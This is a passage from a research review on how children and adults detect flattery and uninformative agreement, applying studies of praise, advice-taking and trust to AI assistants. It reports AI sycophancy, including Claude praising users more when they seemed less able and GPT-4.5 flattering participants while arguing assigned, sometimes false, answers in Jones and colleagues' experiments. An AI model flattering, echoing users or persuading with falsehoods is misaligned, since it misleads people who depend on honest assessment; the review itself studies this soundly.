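The older children rated the incomplete teacher lower regardless of which teacher they saw first. The younger children did so only if they had already seen a complete lesson. Those who saw the incomplete teacher first rated that teacher about as highly as the complete one, even though they knew the toy did four things.

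Another group of 12 children first rated a teacher who called a ball a "cup", and gave an average of only 9.6, which is evidence that young children aren't simply generous to the first person they rate. Eighteen children who first rated someone who named objects correctly still failed to mark down the incomplete lesson afterward, so starting with just any good teacher didn't help. When 32 four-year-olds watched both toy lessons and then chose the better teacher, 72 percent picked the one who gave the complete lesson, regardless of which they had seen first.

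Gweon and Asaba conclude that the younger children probably noticed what was missing but didn't see it as a failing, because they couldn't readily imagine a better lesson. Flattery may escape notice in the same way. If an assistant calls a confusing letter "clear", the applicant may recognize the mistake, as the children did with the ball. But if the assistant praises the letter's real strengths and leaves out its weaknesses, each compliment is accurate, and the applicant has to realize that a good critic would have said more.

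Six-year-olds could do this for toys, so adults should be able to do it for subjects they know well. Someone writing a first cover letter may never have seen a thorough critique of one, and so may be more like the younger children. The study didn't test adults or praise, so this is an extrapolation. If it holds, one example of honest criticism could help a user more than a lot more praise would.

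An incomplete lesson can also change how children learn from the same teacher later. In a study by Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014), six- and seven-year-olds explored a teacher's next toy more widely if the teacher had left out some of the previous toy's functions. They were compensating for an unreliable source. An applicant might similarly reread a letter more carefully after finding that the assistant's praise had left out a flaw.

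### Praise after a failure

A child who knows they have failed and is then told "great!" has reason to doubt the person giving the praise, but could also decide that the work was better than it seemed. In *Association Between Children's Theory of Mind and Responses to Insincere Praise*, Mizokawa (2018) examined which of these happens among 72 Japanese children aged four to six.

Each child acted out two stories with a puppet that represented them. In both stories, the puppet tries to copy a design with colored blocks but runs out of time. A puppet teacher says nothing in the first story and "great!" in the second, without giving a reason. After each story, the child graded their own work as good or not good.

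The analysis covered the 52 children who had graded their work in the first story as not good. After the praise in the second story, 58 percent of them graded their work as good. Their average happiness score was 2.3 out of 3, compared with 0.9 after the silent teacher. Fewer of them wanted to try a difficult puzzle next, 58 percent compared with 73 percent after the first story.

The praise may not account for the whole change in grades. Mizokawa selected only children who gave the lower grade the first time, so any change the second time had to be upward. Every child also heard the story without praise first. A comparison group that heard two stories without praise would have shown how many children change their grade anyway.

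The children's explanations still suggest that many took the praise at face value. When asked why the teacher had said "great!", 27 of the 52 cited the result, such as having completed half of the puzzle. Another 18 thought the teacher was praising their effort. These 18 could accept the praise as sincere without concluding that the puzzle had gone well.

Mizokawa also tested the children's *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people think, including what one person believes about another person's beliefs. Children who scored higher were less likely to believe the praise. Each additional point on the six-point test went with 58 percent lower odds that a child would grade the praised failure as good. But these children may have enjoyed the praise just as much, since the study found no detectable link between theory of mind and how happy the praise made them.

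Even younger children sometimes question unexplained praise. Mizokawa describes a study by Kayo (2002) in which an experimenter walked up to children during free play and said "great!" for no apparent reason. Most two-year-olds smiled and agreed. Most four-year-olds looked confused, and half of them asked what the praise was for. But children who wonder why they were praised may not find the right reason, as the children with the block puzzles showed.

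### What lavish praise says about the person praised

By about age ten, children can also treat praise as evidence of what a teacher thinks of a pupil. Schoneveld and Brummelman (2023), in *You did incredibly well!*, asked 63 Dutch children aged 10 to 13 to read about pairs of pupils who had each got 7 out of 10 questions right. In one story, the teacher told one pupil "You did well!" and the other "You did INCREDIBLY well!" The children said which pupil they thought was smarter and which had worked harder.

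Seventy-nine percent of the children thought the pupil who received the inflated praise was less smart, and 83 percent thought that pupil had worked harder. The children seem to have reasoned that teachers save their strongest praise for pupils who succeed through unusual effort, and that a pupil who needs more effort to get the same score must have less ability. Some explained that the praised pupil probably got worse grades in general. Even when the praise was only "You did well!" and the other pupil received none, 76 percent thought the praised pupil was less smart.

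This reading may be partly right. In a companion experiment, 106 primary school teachers wrote down what they would say to pupils who had done very well on an exam. When the pupil came from a poor family, 23 percent of the teachers' praise was inflated, compared with 14 percent when the family was rich. The teachers also attributed the poorer pupils' success to effort more often. Inflated praise can reveal low expectations, even when the teacher means well. An AI's praise might reveal them too, since Claude praised users more often on reasoning problems when their background suggested low ability.

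The children in this experiment were judging other pupils in a story, but *Does teacher praise make children feel less smart?* (2026) tested the same idea on children who received the praise themselves. In its two experiments, 212 and 225 children aged 7 to 13 entered a virtual-reality classroom and did as well on a task as a virtual classmate. The teacher then praised the child, the classmate, both or neither. There was no evidence that praised children felt less smart or thought that the teacher considered them less smart. The second experiment suggested that they took the praise as a sign that the teacher liked them.

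The two papers differ in more than whose work received the praise. Some of the children in virtual reality were younger than ten and may not yet have understood that effort can make up for low ability. The stories also made children choose which of two pupils was smarter, which could turn a slight suspicion into a firm answer. The results still give reason to doubt that people who see through praise for others will see through praise for themselves. The tracing experiment only partly addresses this doubt, because the children applied to their own tracings what they had learned from watching a teacher praise Johnny. Asaba and colleagues note that young children tend to overrate their own work. A child who thinks a poor tracing is good would see nothing wrong with a teacher who praises it.

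### Children's trust in machines

Children distrust machines that make mistakes, sometimes more than they distrust people who do. In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) had 180 Chinese preschoolers, mostly three- and four-year-olds, learn new words from a voice assistant, a robot or a human that had previously been accurate or inaccurate. The children trusted the accurate machines and distrusted the inaccurate ones, but they generally trusted the human even after errors. Each child met only one informant, so the children could notice that a machine was unreliable without comparing it with another source. However, the errors were misnamed objects, which are easier to catch than omissions.

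Children's tendency to trust humans over robots changes with age. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, Li and Yow (2024) studied 120 children aged three to five in Singapore and found that only the younger ones trusted an inaccurate human more than an inaccurate robot. In *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026) report a similar shift with informants that gestured instead of speaking. Three-year-olds noticed who was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent human, while five-year-olds endorsed accurate robots.

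Children don't necessarily start out suspicious of AI. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), children who had made up stories with a chatbot rated it relatively high for knowledge, although they rated their parents higher overall. If children expect a chatbot to know things, they may need to see several mistakes before they stop believing its compliments.

Older children can judge a machine's niceness separately from its knowledge. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, introduced six- to nine-year-olds to identical-looking robots, describing one as able to think and remember and another as able to feel happiness and love. In the first study, 95 children found the feeling robot nicer. In a later study, children trusted the thinking robot over the feeling one on factual questions, but not in a social situation. Their response to praise is hard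 to predict because praise is both a social gesture and a claim about quality. A child who takes "your drawing is wonderful" as friendliness may not care whether the robot knows anything about drawing.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether children discount praise from an AI that praises everything. The closest work is a pilot project by the Australian research center Digital Child, *Enhancing primary years AI literacy and ethics*. Children aged six to nine compared a voice chatbot designed to "always agree" with one designed to be "careful", and suggested better ways for chatbots to respond. The center has not reported whether the children trusted the two differently, and agreeing with a child's ideas is not the same as praising the child's work. Researchers could adapt the tracing experiment by replacing the two teachers with chatbots that judge the child's own tracings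 instead of Johnny's.

Such a study would also need to ask what children want from a chatbot. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 learners aged 8 to 18 build chatbots. One setting controlled whether the chatbot changed or kept its answer when a user disagreed. Some children deliberately made chatbots that gave wrong answers, and still called them trustworthy because they did what their makers intended. Older students were more likely to link trust to openness about how a chatbot works and to confidence that matches its accuracy. A child who thinks a chatbot's job is to cheer people up could notice that it praises everything and still consider it trustworthy.

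## How adults mistake agreement for accuracy

The children in the tracing experiment could see for themselves which tracings were good. Adults who ask for advice about a tax rule or a cover letter often can't check the answer, and may never find out whether it was right. They can tell whether the advisor agrees with them, though, and people tend to trust advisors who do. This habit works fairly well unless the advisor echoes the person asking instead of forming an independent opinion.

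### Why agreement is a reasonable clue

Suppose a judge and an advisor answer the same two-option questions, such as whether an event happened before or after 1950. The judge is right with probability a and the advisor with probability b. Their judgments are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other any more or less likely. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so, as Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, set out:

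agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If the judge is right 70 percent of the time and the advisor 80 percent, they agree on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 percent of questions. An advisor who is right 60 percent of the time agrees with the same judge on 54 percent, and one who guesses agrees on 50 percent. A judge who never learns the answers can therefore still rank advisors correctly by counting agreements. The count understates how accurate good advisors are, though, because even a perfect advisor would agree with this judge only 70 percent of the time.

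The same formula limits how often an honest advisor can agree. Over a long record, no independent advisor agrees with a better-than-chance judge more often than the judge is right. Solving the formula for the advisor's accuracy gives:

b = (agreement rate − (1 − a)) ÷ (2a − 1)

If an advisor always agrees with a judge who is right 70 percent of the time, the advisor's calculated accuracy, b, is 175 percent. That is impossible, so the advisor can't be independent. This becomes clear fairly quickly, because even an independent advisor who is always right would agree with this judge ten times in a row only about 3 percent of the time.

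To notice this, judges have to know how often they are wrong. If the same judge believes they are right 95 percent of the time, they would expect a perfect advisor to agree ten times in a row with a probability of 60 percent, so the streak looks unremarkable. A judge who thinks they are never wrong would expect a perfect advisor to agree every time. Overconfidence also makes honest advisors look worse. The advisor who is right 80 percent of the time agrees with the judge on 62 percent of questions, and a judge who puts their own accuracy at 95 percent will conclude that this advisor is right only 63 percent of the time. The echo seems close to perfect, though it is right exactly as often as the judge and adds no new information.

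Counting agreements also works less well for people who know little about the subject. If two advisors differ in accuracy by 20 points, their rates of agreement with a judge who is right 70 percent of the time differ by 8 points. That gap shrinks to less than 4 points for a judge who is right 59 percent of the time, and to zero for one who is guessing. Pescetelli and Yeung simulated groups of agents that learned whom to trust without feedback, and the agents that performed worst were also the worst at telling good advisors from bad ones.

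### Weighting agreement by confidence

Judges can do better by considering how sure they were of each answer. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in an earlier draft of the same paper, give the example of a judge who is 80 percent sure of an answer and then hears the advisor disagree. The judge has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, so the advisor has a 20 percent chance of being right. If the advisor had agreed, that chance would have been 80 percent. The judge can estimate the advisor's accuracy by averaging these probabilities over many questions. Simply counting agreements would score every agreement as 100 percent and every disagreement as zero.

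Agreement is evidence of an advisor's accuracy only when the judge has good reason to be confident in their own answer. Suppose the judge gets 90 percent of the easy questions right and can only guess on the hard ones, with half the questions in each group. On the hard questions, every independent advisor agrees with the judge half the time, regardless of the advisor's accuracy. On the easy ones, an advisor with 80 percent accuracy agrees 74 percent of the time, and an advisor with 60 percent accuracy agrees 58 percent of the time.

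However, this refinement doesn't protect the judge from an echo, an advisor who always agrees. If the judge's confidence matches their accuracy on both kinds of question, the echo's average score is 70 percent, which is its true accuracy. But the independent advisor, who is right 80 percent of the time, scores only about 60 percent because the rule still marks down every disagreement. The echo's lead shrinks from 38 points under plain counting to about 10, so the judge still prefers the less accurate advisor. If the judge is overconfident, the echo's score rises with the judge's confidence.

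### Experiments with dots

Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people use agreement in this way. Participants saw two boxes of dots on a screen for about a sixth of a second and judged which contained more. The software adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone right about 71 percent of the time. Participants said how sure they were, heard a recorded opinion from one of several virtual advisors, and could then revise their answer. One group heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, which let them work out whether the advisor had been right. The other group got no feedback on individual answers.

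The researchers measured trust in two ways. Every two blocks, participants rated each advisor's accuracy, trustworthiness and similar qualities. The researchers also calculated each advisor's influence, which is how much the participant's confidence changed after the advisor agreed, minus how much it changed after the advisor disagreed.

In the first experiment, the advisors' answers were independent of the participants'. Two advisors were right 80 percent of the time and two 60 percent, and each gave advice 100 times. The more accurate advisors had more influence on the 46 participants, both with and without feedback. So did advisors who were always right when they said "I'm sure". People can learn something about an advisor's accuracy, then, without seeing the correct answers. It is less clear whether they learn as much as they would with feedback. Each group had only 23 people, and in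 the group without feedback, the higher ratings for accurate advisors could have been due to chance.

In the second experiment, the researchers separated agreement from accuracy by programming four advisors to respond differently depending on whether the participant's first answer was right. The table shows the intended pattern for a participant who is right 70 percent of the time. The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule.

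| Advisor's accuracy | Overall agreement | Agrees when participant is right | Agrees when participant is wrong | Chance participant is right after agreement | Chance participant is right after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 93% | 50% | 81% | 25% |
| 80% | 60% | 79% | 17% | 92% | 38% |
| 60% | 80% | 79% | 83% | 69% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% | 64% | 50% | 75% | 63% |

The advisor in the third row shares the participant's errors. It agrees slightly more often when the participant is wrong, so an ideal judge would become slightly less confident after hearing it agree. Errors can overlap like this without any flattery. For example, an applicant who learned to write cover letters from online guides that were also in an assistant's training data may share the assistant's mistaken ideas about what makes a good letter.

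Another 46 people took part, half with feedback and half without. In the group without feedback, ratings of these advisors depended on agreement, with no detectable effect of accuracy. The advisors' influence also depended mainly on agreement, though accuracy had a small, statistically borderline effect. The confidence-weighted rule could explain that small effect, since people tend to be surer when they are right, and the accurate advisors agreed with more of the participants' right answers.

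When participants got feedback, accuracy influenced their ratings most, but they still rated advisors who agreed with them more often as more competent than equally accurate ones who agreed less. People may simply like agreement, even when they have better evidence to go on. Advisors with a history of agreeing also had more influence when they disagreed, so participants were carrying their opinion of an advisor from one question to the next, rather than just dismissing unwelcome answers.

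In the third experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung tested the role of confidence more directly. They gave 48 people three advisors who were each right 70 percent of the time and agreed equally often overall. One tended to agree with correct answers that the participant was sure of, another tended to agree with correct answers that the participant was unsure of, and the third ignored confidence. People rated the first advisor highest when they got no feedback but lowest when they did. With feedback, they preferred the advisor who agreed with them when they were unsure, which is when support is most useful.

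The results without feedback moderately favor the confidence-weighted rule over plain counting, which would have rated all three advisors the same. But the first advisor's lead over the second could have been due to chance, and the rule wrongly predicted that the second would come last.

These habits may also help explain how groups form around shared errors. In another of Pescetelli and Yeung's simulations, half the agents initially leaned toward one answer and half toward the other. Without feedback, agents came to trust those who shared their lean. When they also chose whom to consult based on trust, the two groups' biases persisted. The biases faded if agents consulted each other at random or regularly learned the right answers.

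### Choosing which advisor to hear

The participants in those experiments couldn't choose their advisors. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) gave a total of 360 participants that choice across nine experiments. Each participant answered questions with one advisor, then with another, and then chose which of the two to hear from on each new question.

Three of the experiments used the dots task without feedback. The other six used questions about 20th-century events, three with feedback during the learning phase and three without. In most of these, participants said whether an event happened before or after a given date. In the two that set accuracy against agreement, they placed the event on a timeline. The table shows how often the average participant picked the first advisor named in each row.

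| Choice | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate over agreeing | 54% | 49% | 83% |

With feedback, people overwhelmingly chose the accurate advisor over the agreeing one, and they showed no clear preference between an advisor who agreed more and one who agreed less. Without feedback, they preferred the more agreeing advisor in both tasks. It is uncertain whether feedback weakened the preference for more agreement, since the difference between 63 percent without feedback and 52 percent with it could have been due to chance.

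The agreement formula helps explain why people without feedback recognized the more accurate advisor in the dots task but not in the dates task. In the dots task, the more accurate advisor would be expected to agree with participants about five more times than the other over 60 questions. In the dates task, participants were right only 59 percent of the time and had just 15 questions with each advisor, so the expected difference was about half an agreement, which is too small to notice.

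The bottom row is more surprising. Without feedback, people's choices averaged close to an even split between the accurate and agreeing advisors. Some people chose the accurate advisor every time, some chose the agreeing one every time, and others fell at every point in between. *Psychology of advisor choice*, a chapter of Jaquiery's thesis, predicts that people without feedback would choose the agreeing advisor if they judged advisors only by agreement.

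Jaquiery and Yeung suggest several explanations. Some people may care more about accuracy and others about agreement, so their preferences cancel out in the average. Some may have become suspicious of an advisor who agreed even when they were guessing. Others may have had no basis for choosing and picked a favorite arbitrarily. Each person took part in only one experiment, so we don't know whether someone who prefers agreement in one setting would prefer it in another.

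In the dots version, the agreeing advisor's rate of agreement was a clue that it wasn't independent. It agreed 80 percent of the time, but if someone is right 71 percent of the time, an independent advisor can be expected to agree with them on at most 71 percent of questions. Over 60 questions, that is the difference between 48 agreements and about 43. Few people would keep such a count, and they would also need to know accurately how often they were wrong.

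Participants who chose the agreeing advisor gave up useful help. In the dots task, this advisor agreed equally often with right and wrong answers, so its agreement had a likelihood ratio of 1, like indiscriminate praise. During the learning phase, the accurate advisor raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, while the agreeing one did not improve it. On the timeline, the accurate advisor reduced average error by almost 10 years and the agreeing one by about a year and a half.

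### How advisors lose a reputation

An advisor's reputation also depends on how people combine good and bad experiences. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions, which Yaniv and Kleinberger attribute to people knowing the reasons for their own opinions but not the advisor's. Advisors' reputations formed quickly, and people revised them unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

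This unevenness could protect an advisor who echoes the user. Without feedback, disagreement is often the only visible sign that an advisor might be wrong, and it is an unreliable one. In the earlier example, the judge is right 70 percent of the time and an independent advisor is right 80 percent of the time. Over 100 questions they disagree on 38, and the advisor is right on 24 of those. A judge who treats each disagreement as the advisor's mistake will count those 24 correct answers as errors. An advisor who always agrees gives the judge no such reason to trust it less.

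People can still recognize some poor advice without feedback, as Jaquiery and Yeung note, citing Yaniv and Kleinberger. This should be easiest when the person receiving the advice knows something about the subject and the advisor makes large, independent errors. Someone who remembers that the first moon landing was in the late 1960s can distrust an advisor who says 1935 without being told the correct year. But they have no such reason to distrust an advisor who repeats their own guess of 1967, even though it is also wrong.

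### From bare answers to praise

These advisors only gave answers, such as "left" or "before", and never praised anyone. Each question had one correct answer, and participants had little reason to take it personally. Experiments with conversational AI advisors come closer to how people use an assistant, but these results can't show how someone would respond to hearing that their own cover letter is excellent.

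An assistant that praises everything will also agree with some users more often than others. Suppose an applicant has written ten letters and thinks eight of them are good. If the assistant praises all ten, it agrees with the applicant eight times. It would agree only three times with a less confident applicant who thinks three of the ten are good. If both judge the assistant by agreement, the confident applicant will trust it and the doubtful one won't, although it treated them identically. The doubtful applicant might instead welcome the praise and decide that the letters are better than they seemed, as many of the children in Mizokawa's study did after "great!". Participants in the dots experiments had no similar reason to hope that the advisor was right.

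The experimenters also made participants commit to an answer before hearing any advice. An applicant who pastes in a letter and asks "Is this good?" may not have formed an opinion yet. If the praise shapes that opinion, the applicant will agree with the assistant only because it praised the letter. Writing down a grade before asking would at least give the applicant something to compare with the praise.

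The instructions may have made participants more trusting. According to *Psychology of advisor choice*, people in the first dots experiment read that advice is not always correct, but also that "if you use the advice you will perform better on the task". A new user of an AI assistant gets no such assurance from a neutral experimenter, though the assistant's maker may tell them something similar.

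## Whether people learn from an AI's record of errors

A conversational AI gives reasons and responds to objections, unlike the advisors in the dots and dates experiments. A fluent argument may distract people from a poor record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn how reliable such an advisor is. Their four experiments varied how often the AI had been right and whether participants found out.

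### Five conversations with an advisor

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They got about half right. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool. (It falls.)

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor in a chat window, spending up to five minutes on each question and answering it again afterward. Some groups then saw the correct answer. The advisor in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Participants read that the advisor might not always be correct, but not that it had instructions to take a side.

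The first four conversations established the AI's record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. These conversations covered questions on which participants had felt sure of their answers, so that they would learn a lot about the AI when they found out the right ones. In the fifth conversation, the AI always argued against the participant's first answer. The table shows how often participants adopted the AI's answer to this last question, as a measure of how much they relied on it.

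| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI conversation | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, AI conversation | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3, one-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3, one-line AI hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
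| 4, AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The overall level of persuasion differs between experiments partly because the last question was chosen differently. In Experiments 1 and 2, it was a question on which the participant was very unsure. In Experiment 3, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI always argued for a falsehood. In Experiment 4, it was one of the questions the participant had answered most confidently, whether rightly or wrongly.

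### What feedback changed

The 123 undergraduates in Experiment 1 got feedback and relied less on the AI if it had been wrong. But an AI that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61 percent of them.

Someone who judged the AI only by those four conversations should have resisted it. Participants' ratings implied that they were about 60 percent sure of their first answer to the last question. Under the uniform prior used earlier for praisers, an advisor with four errors in four attempts has a 1 in 6 chance of being right next time. Its disagreement should therefore raise a participant's confidence in that answer from 60 to 88 percent.

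But most participants had probably used AI before. Suppose someone has already seen an AI get seven of eight similar questions right, which by the same formula gives it an 80 percent chance of being right next time. Four errors would lower that chance only to 8 ÷ 14, or 57 percent. If the AI then disagrees with the person on the last question, the two answers are almost equally likely to be right. If it had been right in two of the four conversations, its chance would be 71 percent, and siding with it would make sense. Much of the persuasion in Experiment 1 could therefore reflect firm expectations that four conversations were too few to change.

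Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 undergraduates who got no feedback, and the AI's record made no difference. Nearly everyone gave in, though, which left little room for a good record to help. The two experiments also used different students at different times. In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues dealt with both problems by randomly assigning 420 undergraduates to get feedback or not, and by choosing a last question on which people were harder to persuade. With feedback, the AI that had always been right persuaded 67 percent and the one that had never been right persuaded 21 percent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Each group without feedback had about 50 people, so a good record might still help a little in that condition, but a benefit of much more than 10 percentage points is unlikely.

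### Why the record was hard to read without feedback

Participants without feedback sometimes resisted false claims. In the first conversation of Experiment 2, when the AI disagreed with participants, it persuaded 88 percent of them if it argued for the truth and 54 percent if it argued for a falsehood. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points when participants were 90 percent confident, and about 1 point when they were 50 percent confident. But resisting a false claim didn't make people warier of the AI later. The researchers suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable. Similarly, an applicant might reject an AI's claim that a clumsy opening is "gripping" and still believe its next compliment.

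*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found little sign that a mistake damages later trust. After the AI contradicted something participants were almost certain of, they revised their beliefs on the next task 10.7 percent of the time, compared with 22.0 percent otherwise. Most of that gap arose because some people rarely revise their beliefs at all. Adjusting for this and other differences reduced the gap to 0.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

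Jones and colleagues' design also kept participants from judging the AI by how often it agreed with them, as people normally do when they can't check an advisor's answers. The AI agreed with the participant's first answer in exactly two of the first four conversations, however accurate it was. An AI that was always right agreed with the two answers the participant had got right, and one that was never right agreed with the two the participant had got wrong. Participants felt about equally sure of all four answers, so weighting agreement by confidence wouldn't have helped them tell the AIs apart. If a participant was 95 percent sure each time, two agreements and two disagreements would average out to an estimated accuracy of 50 percent for either AI.

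Participants in Experiments 2 and 3 had almost nothing to judge the AI by except the quality of its arguments, so the experiments don't show that people ignore usable evidence. In ordinary use, people could also consider whether the AI agreed with them, but that would favor an AI that simply echoed them.

### Hints and human advisors

Experiment 3 also tested whether people learn about the AI as a conversation partner or just learn whether its answers are worth following. Half the participants saw only a message naming the supposedly correct answer, instead of having a conversation. These hints persuaded 17 percent overall, compared with 42 percent for conversations. With feedback, a good record made hints more persuasive too, and there was no clear difference in how much it helped hints and conversations. The record affected the change in participants' confidence about twice as much in conversations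 as with hints, but this result only just reached statistical significance.

People may learn how far to trust a chatbot as they would a faulty fuel gauge, by noting how often it is right. Conversation makes the chatbot more persuasive whatever its record. After four known errors, the AI still persuaded 21 percent by arguing, compared with 6 percent by hinting.

In Experiment 4, 263 adults recruited online discussed the questions with either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, and all got feedback. Across the five conversations, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83 percent of the time and the human advisor's 65 percent of the time. A good record helped the AI on the last question but had no detectable benefit for human advisors.

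This doesn't mean people trust advice more because it comes from an AI. Nobody told participants which kind of advisor they had, and those with a human partner guessed "AI" about half the time. The human advisors also had to defend whatever answer they were given, often on subjects they knew little about, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. A correct answer may not improve an advisor's reputation much if the explanation is bad.

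### Trust starts high

Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. In their first conversation in Experiment 4, participants gave in to the AI 83 percent of the time when it disagreed with them, compared with 50 percent for a human advisor. After the AI had given four correct answers, they gave in 90 percent of the time, an increase that could be due to chance. In Experiment 1, an AI that was right half the time persuaded 77 percent of those it disagreed with in the first conversation and 54 percent in the fourth.

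The evidence that people lose trust is stronger than the evidence that they don't gain it. Persuasion started at 83 percent, which left little room for improvement, and the AI argued for the truth more often in those first conversations than in the last one. In a fairer comparison, which wasn't planned in advance, a good record raised persuasion from 74 to 90 percent. Just seeing AI advice can also raise trust. In an experiment from *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who received AI advice became more confident in the AI, while the confidence of those who worked alone stayed about the same.

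A trusting listener needs a longer record to learn to discount praise, and without feedback that record may never build up.

### Ratings change more easily than reliance

After the last conversation, participants rated how often the advisor had said something wrong, from 1 for rarely to 7 for very often. In Experiment 2, which had no feedback, they gave the AI that had always been right an average of 3.0, and the other two 4.0. They had some suspicion that the other two were wrong more often, yet all three AIs had just persuaded about 90 percent of them. In Experiment 1, even with feedback, 61 percent of participants followed the advice of the AI that was never right. Just afterward, participants rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7.

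Timing may explain some of this gap, because participants may have begun to doubt the AI only when a questionnaire prompted them to, after they had given their last answer. The pattern also changed in Experiment 3, where participants without feedback no longer rated the never-right AI as wrong more often, though they did find it more deceptive. But the results fit those of Naveed and Fain, who also found that ratings were a poor guide to what people did.

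Participants also couldn't tell an honest mistake from a deliberate one. They separately rated how likely it was that the advisor had made errors and how likely it was that someone had told it to argue for a wrong answer. In Experiment 1, both ratings were just above 4 out of 7 for the AI advisor that was always right and just under 6 for the one that was never right. GPT-4.5 was following instructions and could have answered the questions correctly if asked.

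If an advisor's mistakes are random, a listener should trust all its answers somewhat less, but if its errors all lean one way, the listener should discount only the answers that lean that way. An applicant who attributes undeserved praise to random error may become slightly warier of everything the assistant says, including its grammar corrections, without learning to discount its compliments in particular.

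### Flattery and careful thinking

Jones and colleagues also looked for what made the advisors persuasive by having another AI model label the tactics in 3,563 conversations, after comparing its labels with those of two human raters on a sample. Flattery meant complimenting the participant's intelligence or reasoning, as in "great logic!" The AI advisors used it in about a third of conversations, and human advisors did so in 3 percent.

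When the AI disagreed with a participant, the odds of persuasion were 1.83 times as high in conversations with flattery, after the researchers accounted for other tactics. That is equivalent to a 65 percent chance of persuasion instead of 50 percent. False or misleading arguments could also have persuaded participants, but the link between flattery and persuasion remained when the analysis accounted for those arguments.

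This is a correlation, since nobody assigned flattery at random. The AI may have complimented people who were already changing their minds. To reduce this problem, the researchers also looked only at the AI's opening message and accounted for what the participant had written first, which gave an odds ratio of 2.49. The participant's tone could still explain both the compliment and the change of mind. Flattery also isn't necessary for persuasion. GPT-5 was highly persuasive even though it flattered in only 8 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

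Participants with a higher *need for cognition*, a questionnaire measure of how much someone seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking, tended to be harder to persuade. In the first three experiments, those who scored one standard deviation higher were persuaded about 4 points less. This link was borderline after the researchers corrected for testing ten traits, though it was clearer for changes in confidence. How much participants said they had studied the subject didn't predict resistance.

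*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) found a similar pattern when people solved reasoning problems with an optional chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Across three studies with 1,372 participants, the chatbot's errors reduced accuracy less among people with a higher need for cognition and more among those who trusted AI more. These are correlations too, so they don't show that encouraging users to think harder would have the same benefit.

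### What the experiments leave out

Five short conversations are far fewer than the hundreds a regular user has over months. The three experiments with GPT-4.5 used students at one American university. The adults in Experiment 4 all got feedback, so the finding that people don't learn without feedback comes only from the students. No participant earned more for answering correctly, so they may have put less effort into checking the AI than someone applying for a job would.

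More importantly, the experiments tested learning about errors, and the AI was in some ways the opposite of a flatterer. It was instructed to argue a side, and on the last question it always contradicted the participant. Agreeing with it then meant giving up an opinion, which accepting a compliment doesn't usually require. People might trust a flatterer more readily, or they might find its compliments easier to dismiss than a detailed argument about physics.

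### Other evidence on learning with feedback

Longer experiments confirm that people learn when they see the right answers. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's answer to a visual puzzle, along with its stated confidence, and asked them to judge whether the answer was correct. Participants learned the truth after each of 50 trials and earned a cent for each correct judgment. Some had an overconfident AI, much like an assistant that exaggerates its praise. They learned to correct for the overconfidence, accepting 62 percent of the AI's wrong answers at first but only 19 percent in the last ten trials.

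Li and Steyvers described this learning with a simple model:

log-odds that the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of its stated confidence

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is the weight they give its stated confidence. After each trial, the person compares the outcome with what they expected and adjusts both. If the AI claims 90 percent confidence and is wrong, b and w both fall. People started with w at about 0.69, so they took higher confidence as a sign of accuracy. Someone who fully discounted indiscriminate praise would have a w of zero for it.

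In one group, the AI was right more often when it claimed to be less confident. In that group, 44 percent of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15 percent in the other groups. Those who failed ended up with an average w of 0.01, meaning that on average they had stopped taking confidence as a good sign but hadn't learned to take it as a bad one. Ignoring the signal in this way would be the right response to an assistant whose praise is uninformative. The result therefore suggests that people can learn to do this, at least when they see the correct answer every time.

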